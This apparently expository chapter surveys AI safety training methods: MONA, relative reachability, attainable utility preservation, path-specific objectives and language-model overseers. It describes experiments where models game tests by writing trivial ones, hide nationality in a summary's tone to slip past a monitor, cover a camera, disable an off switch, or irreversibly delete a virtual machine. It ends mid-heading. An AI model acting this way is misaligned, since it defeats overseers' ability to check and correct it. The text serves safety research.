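Here rᵢ is the reward at step i, γ is the discount rate and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval of the action. Without Aᵢ, the MONA objective would be the same as ordinary training with γ = 0.

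Suppose a system writes tests for a program, then writes the program and is rewarded for passing the tests. Careful tests earn 0.9 from the overseer and lead to a program that earns 0.6. Trivial tests earn 0.7 and lead to a program that earns 1. Ordinary training without discounting adds the two rewards, so it reinforces trivial tests, which total 1.7 against 1.5 for careful ones. MONA trains the test-writing step on the overseer's reward alone, so it reinforces careful tests. The program's reward trains only the program-writing step.

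The approval can come from a hand-written rule, human ratings, another AI model or a research team that spends weeks evaluating the action. The main restriction is that the approval should not depend on what actually happened after the action.

### What each kind of agent has an incentive to control

Farquhar and colleagues explain why this works with a causal influence diagram, a kind of graph that BoMAI's designers also used. Its nodes represent decisions, facts about the world, and the quantities the agent maximizes, which are called utility nodes. Arrows run from each node to the nodes it directly affects.

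For example, a bakery's price affects the number of customers, which affects its takings and the length of the queue. If takings are the only utility node, the bakery has an incentive to influence the number of customers, because that number is on a path from the price to the takings. It has no incentive to influence the queue, because no arrow leads from the queue to the takings.

An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a node if it could get more utility by controlling that node directly. In a diagram with one decision, such an incentive can exist only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through the node to a utility node. If such a path exists, the incentive is present for at least some probabilities and utilities that fit the diagram.

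Let aᵢ be the action at step i and sᵢ the state that it directly affects. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every later reward is a utility node, so for every later step j there is a path:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

Under MONA, the only utility nodes for this decision are rᵢ and Aᵢ, and the paths to them stop at sᵢ. This gives the paper's Theorem 3.1:

When choosing aᵢ, an ordinary agent has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i to the end. A MONA agent has a control incentive on sᵢ, rᵢ and Aᵢ, but not on any later state or reward.

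A MONA agent's actions affect later states, and it might have learned how to tamper with later rewards, but its objective gives it no incentive to do so. BoMAI's designers used a locked door to keep the outside world from affecting the reward, whereas MONA removes that influence by leaving later rewards out of the objective.

Under the theorem, the agent still has an incentive to influence Aᵢ, including by misleading the overseer. The theorem depends on the diagram having no arrow from later states to Aᵢ. If the overseer waits to see what happens before giving approval, that arrow exists, and the agent again has an incentive to control what happens later.

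### Tests that are too easy to pass

The first experiment resembles the example above. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received a programming problem and wrote ten tests for it. A second copy of the model, which did not change during training, rated whether each test was valid and correct. The first model then wrote a program and earned a reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. The test ratings counted for a tenth as much as the program's score.

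Farquhar and colleagues trained the model ten times with each method, using different random seeds but identical rewards. After about 500 training steps, ordinary training had produced strong reward hacking. When asked for a program that sorts a list, the model wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. Later it settled on programs that always returned the same constant. These programs earned high rewards but did badly on tests the researchers had withheld. MONA earned lower rewards during training but did better on the withheld tests.

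Oddly, the prompt told the model that it was a bad programmer and should write an incorrect solution. The researchers added this handicap to leave room for improvement, because Gemini was already good at such problems. They report that ordinary training also led to reward hacking without the handicap, but that the model then learned nothing new from MONA.

A trivial test can be correct, so it isn't obvious why MONA avoids trivial tests. In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, who co-wrote the paper, said that if the ratings measured only correctness, training would not push the model towards either kind of test, and the model's initial habits would determine which kind it wrote. He thinks the rater also slightly preferred more thorough tests, although it was told to judge only correctness. The researchers did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

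So removing the long-run incentive was only part of the explanation. The honest action also had to score at least slightly better than the first step of the hack, or the model had to be unlikely to try the hack. Lindner expects this to be true in most real cases, because preparations for reward hacking tend to look odd to a person. That seems plausible for crude preparations, but less so for ones that look like ordinary good work.

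### Loan decisions with a hidden signal

In the second experiment, the same model judged invented loan applications. It first summarized each application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only that summary. A monitoring model penalized any mention of nationality in the summary.

Farquhar and colleagues labelled every Welsh applicant "accept" and every English applicant "reject", so nationality predicted the label perfectly. Whether an applicant's income exceeded their expenses predicted the label correctly only 70% of the time. A correct decision scored 1 and a wrong one scored −1, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

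Ordinary training scored above 0.4 in five runs while almost never triggering the monitor. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. In one example, a Welsh teacher earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, and the summary described her debt-to-income ratio as very low. When the researchers changed her nationality to English and nothing else, the summary described her as having very little disposable income. Switching nationalities across the data greatly lowered the model's score, which confirms that its decisions depended on nationality. MONA scored about 0.4, and switching nationalities made little difference to its score.

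The monitor seems to have mattered little. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed its effect, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and ordinary training still produced the hidden signal. They suspect that Gemini already tended not to mention nationality. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce hidden signals, but it is weak evidence that monitoring causes them.

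The researchers also tested whether the writer and the reader of the summary had to cooperate. They gave the summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini and compared its decisions with the trained model's. Early in ordinary training, the untrained copy did almost as well, so the tone influenced even a reader that had never learned a code. Later, the trained model did clearly better, which suggests that it had learned to write and read its own signals.

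Farquhar and colleagues also built a bidding game in which they expected ordinary training to lead two agents to take turns winning auctions for a penny. The agents tried signals, such as an opening bid of 0.01 to indicate a low limit, but never settled on a stable arrangement, so the game could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### A grid world with a camera

The third experiment varies the horizon directly. An agent moves around a four-by-four grid with two boxes and a hole in the bottom-left corner. Pushing a box into the hole earns 1, and each step subtracts 0.01. The episode ends when a camera at the right-hand end of the bottom row detects a box going into the hole. The designers want the agent to push in one box. But if it first blocks the camera's view with a box, it can push both boxes into the hole and earn 2.

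The camera stops the agent from continuing, so covering it prevents interference in much the same way as removing the stop switch does.

The researchers computed the agent's behaviour exactly using value iteration, which works backwards from the end of a plan to find the best total reward over the next M steps. M = 1 gives MONA, and M = 50, the maximum length of an episode, gives ordinary reinforcement learning. To calculate the approval, they found the best behaviour under a corrected reward, which gives 1 for the first box and −1 for any further box. The approval for an action was the future reward that this behaviour would earn after it.

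An invented starting position shows why the horizon matters. Suppose the agent can push one box into the hole in 6 steps, or cover the camera and push in both boxes in 15. The first plan earns 1 − 0.06 = 0.94, and the second earns 2 − 0.15 = 1.85. Without any approval, there are three possible results:

- With a horizon below 6, neither plan earns anything within the window, so the agent has nothing to guide it and fails.
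- With a horizon from 6 to 14, it can see the reward for one box but not for both, so it does what the designers want.
- With a horizon of 15 or more, it covers the camera.

The middle range is less safe than this suggests, because the window moves forward with the agent. If the agent's first few steps happen to bring it closer to covering the camera as well, the rest of the longer plan may then fit inside the window.

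The actual results show the same three kinds of behaviour. With perfect approval, the agent didn't need a long horizon. The one-step agent already did what the designers wanted, because the approval indicated which moves brought a box closer to the hole. Even with perfect approval, though, the agent became more likely to cover the camera as the horizon grew.

Random errors in the approval made the one-step agent less reliable. Being one step closer to the hole is worth only about 0.01, so even small errors can send the agent the wrong way. As the errors grew, the agent needed a longer horizon to perform well, because a longer horizon brings the real reward for a box into the calculation. Even with large errors, there was a horizon at which the agent performed well without covering the camera.

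Removing the approval also made the agent need a longer horizon to complete the task, but it led to less camera-covering than very noisy approval did. This is probably because random errors in the approval sometimes give high approval to positions on the way to covering the camera.

The safe range also depended on how hard the camera was to cover. In another version, the boxes were partly see-through, and the agent needed one, two or three of them to block the view. The more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could be before the agent covered the camera. Designers of a real system would not know how many steps the easiest hack takes.

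Farquhar and colleagues repeated the comparison with a neural network that learned by trial and error. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) calculated the final rates from the data that Farquhar's team released. With ordinary training, the network covered the camera and pushed in both boxes in 91.5% of episodes, and pushed in only one box in 7.7%. With MONA, these rates were 0% and 99.9%.

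This could have happened because the MONA network never discovered the camera trick. To check, the researchers started MONA training with a network that always covered the camera. This network unlearned the trick and learned the intended behaviour about as quickly as a new network did. MONA therefore evidently changes what training reinforces as well as what the network tries.

### When approval depends on outcomes

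In another version of the loan experiment, an untrained copy of Gemini read each summary and made a decision. The score for that decision was used as the approval reward for the summary. Training still covered only one step at a time, and the reward for a summary did not depend on the model's own later decisions.

The model again hid a signal of nationality in the tone of its summaries, because this led the untrained copy to make decisions that scored well. In the causal influence diagram, an arrow now led from the later decision to the approval, so the summary writer had an incentive to control that decision.

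A selection loop that forecasts outcomes has the same problem. Suppose it chooses among summaries, and Y is the score of the loan decision that follows. If the predictor has learned that a gloomy tone makes rejection more likely, it forecasts a higher score for a gloomy summary of an English applicant than for a neutral one. The loop then picks the gloomy summary, even though it makes only one choice and plans no later steps. As with the chess network, the forecast already covers everything up to the target.

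Alternatively, Y can be the rating the overseer will give the summary today, before anyone makes a decision. The gloomy summary then has the highest forecast only if the overseer would rate it highest. This version could still favour summaries that fool the overseer, but a summary doesn't get a higher forecast for later effects that the overseer doesn't anticipate.

There are several possibilities between these two. Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways of producing approval, roughly from safest to least safe:

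1. The overseer judges whether the action would help if the overseer had to finish the task.
2. The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the AI system continues. The main experiments used this method.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market, whose traders might notice the hidden signal and simply forecast a high score.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score. The untrained copy of Gemini played this part.
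5. The AI system finishes the task in a simulator.
6. The AI system finishes the task in reality, which is the same as ordinary reinforcement learning.

The paper's theorems about performance lead to the same concern. If the approval for an action is the future reward that an expert would earn from there, the policy improvement theorem implies that a MONA agent does at least as well as the expert. If the expert is optimal, so is the agent. So training on one step need not limit performance, but "optimal" refers to the reward as written. In the grid world, the agent behaved well because its approval came from the corrected reward. Approval based on the flawed reward would have led even a one-step agent to cover the camera.

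### Does approval bring the long run back?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected to one-step training on similar grounds in 2020. He argued that an overseer who wants a capable system must approve actions based on their long-run consequences. The system will then do well by planning for those consequences, just as it would under ordinary training.

He supported this with an equivalence. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s, and let s′ be the next state. Now define a reward:

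R = M(s, a) − γ × (the highest approval available in s′)

Every one-step training set-up has a far-sighted equivalent, because a far-sighted agent that maximizes the total of R behaves exactly like a one-step agent that maximizes M. For example, if an action has an approval of 8, the best next action has an approval of 6 and γ is 0.9, then R is 8 − 0.9 × 6 = 2.6. The far-sighted agent values the action at 2.6 + 0.9 × 6 = 8, which equals its approval.

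One reply was that any behaviour is optimal for some reward function, so the equivalence doesn't show which behaviour approval is likely to favour. Even approval assigned at random would match some reward function, but an agent that follows it has no particular tendency to gain power. The argument therefore has to depend on how overseers decide what to approve.

Ngo gave the example of an agent that collects berries. If the overseer approves of actions that should lead to more berries, the agent learns to gather resources and power, because these help it collect more. The reply was that an overseer who saw the agent trying to take over the world to get berries would disapprove. Ngo answered that an overseer who can recognize such actions could also penalize them under ordinary training.

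His opponents thought the two methods would still differ in how much damage a small mistake does. A flawed reward can lead the agent to a disastrous plan, because the agent searches for whatever scores highest over many steps. Flawed approval is less likely to do this, because someone has to approve each step. For example, a simulated racing boat learned to go round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each move would not have approved of the circling.

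Ngo also argued that a one-step agent could manipulate its overseer. In his example, which Filan raised in the interview, an AI system writes a book one paragraph at a time. To judge the first paragraph, the overseer imagines how the book will continue. If the system is working towards a book full of pro-AI propaganda, the overseer may imagine the propaganda, find it convincing and reward the paragraph that leads to it.

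An overseer might avoid this by imagining the rest only vaguely. Ngo doubted that vague imagining would work for difficult tasks. To reward a system for making the right bolts for a rocket months before launch, an overseer has to foresee the design in detail. Ngo thought that anyone who could do that could probably also foresee persuasive text in detail.

Another reply was that many separate approvals would have to fit together to produce a dangerous plan. Ngo answered that they are not really separate, since each one estimates the same long-run result. The two sides largely agreed that they differed mainly over whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. Some of his opponents also hoped that AI assistants would make the overseer more capable than the system in training. Both sides accepted that training on one step at a time does not ensure that a system thinks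 only one step ahead.

The loan experiment with the untrained copy of Gemini supports Ngo on the central point, because the long-run incentive returned once approval tracked outcomes, even though training still covered only one step.

The main experiments support his opponents' claim about small mistakes. The test rater was not told to consider how thorough the tests were. The model learned to exploit that flaw under ordinary training but not under MONA, although both used the same ratings. However, these experiments don't cover the case that worried Ngo most, where an overseer has to foresee complicated consequences to train a capable system. Checking whether a test is correct takes little foresight, and in the grid world the approval came from a calculation that already counted the second box as a mistake.

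Approval also does not rule out power-seeking that the overseer understands and wants. If the owner of the workshop sees that buying machines will pay off and approves every purchase, MONA would train the system to keep buying. MONA removes the incentive to gain resources only where the overseer doesn't see the benefit or objects to the method.

### Long steps and lost performance

MONA can't prevent a hack that fits into one step. In the programming experiment, the model sometimes wrote a program that listed the expected answer to each test. A penalty for long programs discouraged this, but MONA did not. The choice of step length therefore affects safety, because a system can do a great deal of damage in a step that covers a whole day's work on a computer. Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to use steps short enough for an overseer to evaluate accurately, though it may be hard to determine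 how short that is for a very capable system.

They also suggest a compromise in which training counts the actual rewards for the next M steps and uses approval for later steps. A longer horizon usually makes a system both more capable and more likely to find multi-step hacks, but not always. In one of their examples, a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent earns −91, because the choice that looks best over two steps leads to a large loss in the third. They therefore can't prove that a given horizon rules out every hack that needs more steps.

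Judging each action before its outcome is known makes the system safer but also reduces its performance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved of it in advance. Ngo similarly pointed out that ordinary training can reward an email after the reply arrives, while MONA requires a judgement when the system sends it.

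For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they expected people to detect and correct. They proposed it for later systems whose strategies people can't follow. They also noted that MONA removes only an incentive that comes from training, so a system that has acquired a long-range goal in some other way could still pursue it.

### Approval from a trained model

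Perfect approval will not be available outside a grid world, so Heath replaced it with a model of the overseer, made of two simple classifiers trained on examples from the camera environment. One estimated the probability that an action belonged to the intended behaviour, and the other estimated the probability that it belonged to the hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

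In the best run, the agent never used the hack of covering the camera and pushing in both boxes, but it did what the designers wanted in only 11.9% of episodes. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. Training was also very short, at 1,536 steps compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most of his results come from a single run. Longer training might improve the agent's performance, or it might bring back the hack.

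The design also loses one of MONA's main advantages. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA to work even when nobody can tell that a hack is taking place, but a classifier needs labelled examples of the hack to recognize it.

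## Penalties for side effects in grid worlds

Unlike Heath, other researchers have tried to penalize side effects in general, so nobody has to list them or label examples in advance. For a selection loop, this means subtracting a penalty from the forecast target, which raises the question of how much of the world the target should cover.

A target that covers only a local result ignores harm elsewhere. For example, a loop that maximizes a bakery's takings this week gives no weight to the smoke its ovens send into the school next door. If the owner adds a penalty for every predicted change in the neighbourhood, the loop takes the smoke into account. But a target this broad can also give the loop a reason to control things unrelated to the bakery. Its score would drop if the school built a gym, so it has a reason to stop the school from building one.

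### Three things to compare the world with

How serious this is depends on what the penalty compares the world with. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, tested several options in small grid worlds. At each step, their agent receives:

r − β × d(s; s′)

Here r is the reward for the task, s is the state the agent has reached, s′ is a baseline state, d measures how far s deviates from s′, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The weight matters because some tasks require irreversible changes. It should be low enough that an agent will break eggs to make an omelette, but high enough that it won't break a vase to save a few steps.

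The main measure d is relative reachability. The reachability of a state is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get there, or 0 if it can't get there. The penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states, compared with the baseline. With γ = 0.9, the loss for a state that is two steps from the baseline state but five steps from the agent's actual state is 0.81 − 0.59 = 0.22.

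The three baselines are:

- **Starting state:** the world as it was when the agent began.
- **Inaction from the start:** the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted.
- **Inaction from the current step:** the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing instead of its last action.

Two worlds with conveyor belts show how these penalties can go wrong. In the sushi world, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry person, who eats it at the end. The agent only has to reach a goal square, and can get there equally fast whether or not it takes the dish off the belt. Once the person has eaten the sushi, every state that includes the dish is unreachable. The starting-state baseline would penalize the agent for that loss, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the person can eat it.

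In the vase world, a vase breaks if it reaches the end of the belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken if the agent had never acted, so under the baseline of inaction from the start, the agent receives a penalty at every step while the vase is intact. It takes the vase off, collects the reward, and then puts the vase back on the belt to break. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting.

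Comparing against inaction from the current step avoids both problems. The agent receives a single penalty for moving the vase, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back wouldn't cancel that penalty.

The table shows the results for relative reachability with discounting. It includes a third world, where the agent has to push a box out of its way and the shortest route leaves the box stuck in a corner.

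| World | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Inaction from the current step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish away | Leaves the dish alone | Leaves the dish alone |
| Vase | Keeps the vase safe | Puts the vase back to break | Keeps the vase safe |
| Box | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner | Avoids the corner |

An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 out of 1 in the sushi world and 0.98 in the vase world, so the badly chosen baselines caused the harm they were supposed to prevent. The box world did need a penalty, because the agent without one pushed the box into the corner. A cruder measure, based only on how hard it is to return to the baseline state, failed there with all three baselines. Any push makes the exact starting position unreachable, so this measure gives a harmless push the same maximum penalty as a harmful one.

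These results somewhat overstate how well the penalties would work in practice. For each world, Krakovna and colleagues tried eight values of β and kept the one that did best on a score for what the designer really wants, including safety. The agent never saw that score. A designer who could score real side effects that well would have less need for a general penalty.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor baseline. In the paper's example, an agent is driving on a winding road and will crash if at any point it does nothing. Because the penalty is measured against that crash, the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car. Following the road would be a better baseline, but the designer would have to define it for that task.

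### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed a related method called attainable utility preservation (AUP). It measures how much an action changes the agent's ability to achieve a set of other goals, called auxiliary goals:

penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Qᵢ(s, a) is the highest discounted total the agent could earn for auxiliary goal i if it takes action a now and pursues that goal from then on. The symbol ∅ stands for doing nothing. The agent then maximizes:

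R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

R is the reward for the actual task, λ is the weight of the penalty, and the scale is the sum of the Qᵢ(s, ∅). Suppose there are two auxiliary goals, each worth 10 if the agent does nothing. An action that raises one to 13 and lowers the other to 9 has a penalty of 3 + 1 = 4. Dividing by the scale of 20 and multiplying by a λ of 0.67 gives a deduction of about 0.13.

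The auxiliary goals can be random. Turner and colleagues normally used 30 random reward functions, but five were enough in one of their worlds. The idea is that a broken machine or a blocked corridor hinders so many goals that a random sample will usually include some of them.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) was tested in five grid worlds, each with a different side effect for the agent to avoid: pushing a crate into a corner, bumping into a person, disabling its own off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. In the off-switch world, the best outcome is for the agent to be shut down before it finishes its task.

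| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP, looking nine steps ahead | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP without look-ahead | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| AUP, penalizing losses only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
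| Relative reachability, inaction from the start | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| No penalty | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |

The discount rate γ used in the penalty strongly affects what AUP penalizes. At γ = 0.5, being one step further from a goal halves its value, so AUP penalizes almost any movement. At γ = 0.996, an extra step reduces the value by only 0.4%, and the penalty mostly reflects lasting changes. In the crate world, 0.996 worked best, and values closer to 1 did worse because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values. A γ of 0.996 corresponds to an effective horizon of 250 steps, although the episodes lasted at most 20. So even when the task is short, the penalty needs a long horizon to distinguish lasting changes, such as a broken machine, from ordinary movement.

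A follow-up, *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020), used large random worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid whose cells live or die depending on their neighbours. With a single random reward function as its auxiliary goal, the agent completed its tasks while avoiding many side effects. These worlds are much harder than a room with one crate, but still much simpler than an office or a factory.

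### Does AUP penalize gains in power?

AUP penalizes gains in POWER almost directly. POWER averages how well an agent could do across many possible goals, and AUP's penalty adds up the changes in how well it could do at each auxiliary goal. An action that greatly raises the average must therefore change many of the individual values and receive a large penalty.

The reason to penalize gains is that an agent that expects its operators to shut it down can greatly increase its ability to achieve auxiliary goals by preventing the shutdown. A penalty that covers only losses does not discourage this, and the version of AUP with such a penalty disabled the off switch. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalizing gains also makes it harder for an agent to bring about improvements that people want.

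A gain in power can still raise the target by more than the penalty. Suppose the workshop has k = 5, keeping the output counts as doing nothing, and the auxiliary values are proportional to the number of machines. Spending all the output on machines then raises every auxiliary value by a third, whatever the workshop's size. With λ = 7, the deduction is 7/3, or about 2.33. A workshop with three machines would gain 2 goods from buying, so it doesn't buy. A workshop with six machines would gain 4, so it does. The gain grows with the workshop because the target counts goods, but the deduction stays the same because dividing by the scale makes the penalty relative to the power the agent already has.

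In his thesis, Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents power-seeking.

### How far ahead the penalty has to look

The baseline of inaction from the current step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on a moving belt, the vase is still intact a moment later, so the agent gets no penalty. By the time the vase breaks, it would break even if the agent did nothing, so there is again no penalty.

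The same problem explains why AUP without look-ahead disabled the off switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, γ is 0.996, and the agent has two steps to disable the switch. Disabling it now is worth 250, and doing nothing now is worth 249 because the agent could still disable it at the next step. The penalty is therefore 1. If the penalty compared disabling the switch with being shut down, it would be 250.

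The usual fix is to forecast further ahead. The predictor simulates the agent taking the action and then doing nothing for several steps, and compares the result with doing nothing throughout. Nine steps were enough to pass the off-switch test, but a penalty that checks only the ninth step can miss harm that appears in the tenth. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences at all later steps, giving less weight to those further ahead. This requires an accurate model of the whole future, which they had because they built the worlds. In *SAFEPRED*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) consider multi-step forecasts unreliable for judging long-term risks to computers, where conditions can change at any stage.

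A longer forecast also includes how people respond to the agent's actions. Suppose a factory robot spills paint, and a supervisor notices an hour later and shuts the robot down. If the AUP penalty is computed over more than an hour, it includes both the spill and the shutdown, because a robot that is off can't achieve any auxiliary goal. The robot could avoid the larger part of the penalty by hiding the spill. With a one-minute forecast, the robot has no such reason to hide the spill, but the penalty leaves out any damage the paint does after that minute.

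Even a perfect long forecast can fail to prevent side effects if the penalty uses the wrong baseline. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau et al., 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open a door to go to the store. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase and break it. The penalty for opening the door includes the broken vase, whether or not the agent then closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent gets no reward for preventing it by closing the door. Comparing with inaction from the start would fix this, because the vase would be intact if the agent had stayed at home.

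But that same baseline led the agent to rescue a vase and then break it. Closing the door undoes a side effect of the agent's earlier action, while putting the vase back on the belt undoes the point of the task. Neither baseline distinguishes these cases without information about what the designer wanted.

### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

People mind side effects because they may later want something else done in the same place, and the 2020 paper derives its penalty from this. An agent that has smashed the vase cannot later put flowers in it. The agent therefore earns an extra reward for being able to complete a future task, chosen at random from all possible goal states. For each goal, the reward is γ^N, where N is again the number of steps needed to reach it.

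By itself, this reward gives the agent a reason to take food away from someone, because the agent can't do anything with food that the person has eaten. More generally, the agent gets more reward for keeping options open, which many theorists expect to encourage power-seeking. Krakovna and colleagues formally define an interference incentive as present when, with the reward for the current task removed, some policy earns more reward than a baseline policy such as doing nothing. The agent then has a reason to interfere that is unrelated to its task.

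They solve this by comparing the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. The agent gets its reward for a future task only when both would have finished it. With γ = 0.9, if the imaginary agent needs three steps and the real one needs five, the reward is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. If the real one needs only one step, the reward is 0.9³ = 0.73, the same as if it needed three. So the agent loses reward if it becomes less able to do the task than if it had done nothing, but gains none by becoming more able. They prove that this removes interference incentives when each action has only one possible outcome, and in their grid worlds the agent avoided both side effects and interference.

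The cap removes the reward for extra power but doesn't penalize gaining it, so an agent whose main task benefits from more machines can still acquire them. In deterministic worlds, the method creates the same incentives as relative reachability with a baseline of inaction from the start, so it should also reintroduce offsetting. Krakovna and colleagues leave open how to choose the baseline policy.

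### Leaving causal routes out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, remove some of the ways in which an action can raise the score, rather than adding a penalty for side effects. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. The agent maximizes the effect of its actions on the reward, leaving out any effect that passes through the delicate part.

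To compute this, the designer forecasts the reward as if the delicate part developed as it would under some default behaviour, whatever the agent does. In the paper's example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. It earns 1 by going the long way and 10 by going the short way, but a person beside a river is blocking the short way. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short way. In the path-specific forecast, the person stays in the way even if pushed, so pushing has no benefit and the agent goes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short way, because the person's actual position has changed.

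The method also works on the stop switch. It treats being stopped as delicate and calculates the forecast as if the 1% risk remained whatever the system does. Over 100 steps, the forecast is 634 if the system keeps the switch and 629 if it removes it. Removal lowers the forecast by 5 at every horizon because the system gives up 5 and gains nothing. A short horizon can also discourage removal, but only by leaving out all distant effects. A path-specific objective can leave out one route and keep the rest, so the system can still plan for the long run.

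The designer has to choose the right variable for the forecast to hold fixed. If the forecast holds the switch fixed but not whether the operators stop the system, locking the operators out of the building still raises the forecast.

Farquhar and colleagues raise other objections themselves. The agent has no reason to influence the delicate part, but no reason to avoid influencing it either. If removing the switch saved some space worth 6, the agent would remove it. The method is therefore safe only if accidental influence is usually harmless. They call this property stability and know of no general way to prove it. In their simulated recommender, where users' tastes were the delicate part, the method slowed the drift in tastes but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because users came to like whatever they saw.

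The forecasts are also hard to check, because they describe a world where the system has removed the switch and the operators go on using it. Nobody can observe such a world, so experiments alone generally can't establish these effects beyond a single step. The designer needs a simulator or further assumptions.

### Tests with language-model agents

Calculating how well an agent could pursue 30 random goals is feasible in a grid world but not on the internet. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces the attainable values with scores from other language models. Each of these overseers scores the proposed action and a cautious alternative, and the penalty is the sum of the differences across overseers.

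They also adjust λ automatically. With a target of one violation in ten steps and their step size of 0.1, λ rises by 0.09 after a step with one avoidable violation and falls by 0.01 after a step with none. Over time, this keeps the violation rate close to the target.

Tests of the method used text adventure games from MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that labels actions such as lying and stealing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the games, and five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, acted as overseers. The table gives averages over ten runs of one game.

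| Method | Violations | Game reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the most cautious action | 0% | 35.0 |
| Penalty, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Penalty, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Penalty, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At the loosest target, the penalty cut violations by about two fifths without any apparent loss of reward. In a separate coding test, scores from weaker models also limited how often a stronger model's deliberately flawed code was accepted.

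This is weaker evidence for AUP than it may seem. The cautious alternative was the action with the fewest violations, so someone had already defined what counted as harm, and AUP was designed to make such a definition unnecessary. The overseers watched for harm, dishonesty, unfairness, and threats to autonomy and trust, but none was assigned to watch for gains in power, and their scores need not reflect what the agent will be able to do later. Overman and Bayati also note that the method controls a long-run rate of violations and is not well suited to rare catastrophes. A 5% target is of little use if a single violation can do permanent damage.

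Other recent work measures side effects without trying to penalize them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) gave 11 models 201 office tasks and checked whether they changed anything the user hadn't authorized. They did so in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal. Ambiguous instructions carried the highest risk, but the rate still averaged 8.4% on tasks that contained a trap and no ambiguity. A selection loop whose only target is "the task is complete" would score successful runs with unauthorized changes as highly as successful runs without them.

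Failed runs can do damage too. *LegacyWorld* (2026) came partly from discussions with people in healthcare and administration, who pointed out that a failed agent may still leave altered files and records behind. In *TheMCPCompany* (2025), an agent running on GPT-5 mistakenly and irreversibly deleted a virtual machine.

Deciding what counts as a side effect is difficult even after the agent has acted. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a separate check for unrequested actions, such as adding an extra item to a shopping cart, because a marking scheme written in advance can't list every way a task might go wrong. *SEAM* (2026) tests for hazards, such as medication interactions, that an agent can notice only by combining two facts that look harmless separately. A penalty based on forecasts would need a predictor that combines such facts before the agent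 acts.

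## Recommenders that predict clicks

The recommender systems that choose which videos, songs and articles people see online are probably the most widely used selection loops. According to *Impatient Bandits* (2025), companies commonly train a model to predict the chance that a user will briefly engage with each item, then show the item with the highest predicted chance. The forecast target Y is a click, and the target horizon is one step.

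Suppose a user clicks on 30% of cooking videos and 10% of gossip videos, but would click on 50% of gossip videos after seeing 20 of them. A loop that maximizes the chance of the next click shows her cooking every time. A loop that maximizes clicks over the next 1,000 videos, perhaps a few months of viewing, forecasts 300 clicks for cooking and 2 + 980 × 0.5 = 492 for gossip, so it starts with gossip even though it gets four fewer clicks over the first 20 videos. Changing her taste yields more clicks at any horizon longer than 40 videos.

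The user's new taste is like a machine in the workshop, since it reduces output at first and increases it later. A long horizon also makes the loop favor actions that prevent one kind of interference, which is the user stopping the recommender by closing the app. Anything that makes her less likely to leave, including a habit she regrets, raises a forecast of clicks over several months but hardly affects a forecast of the next click.

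### Users who can be polarized

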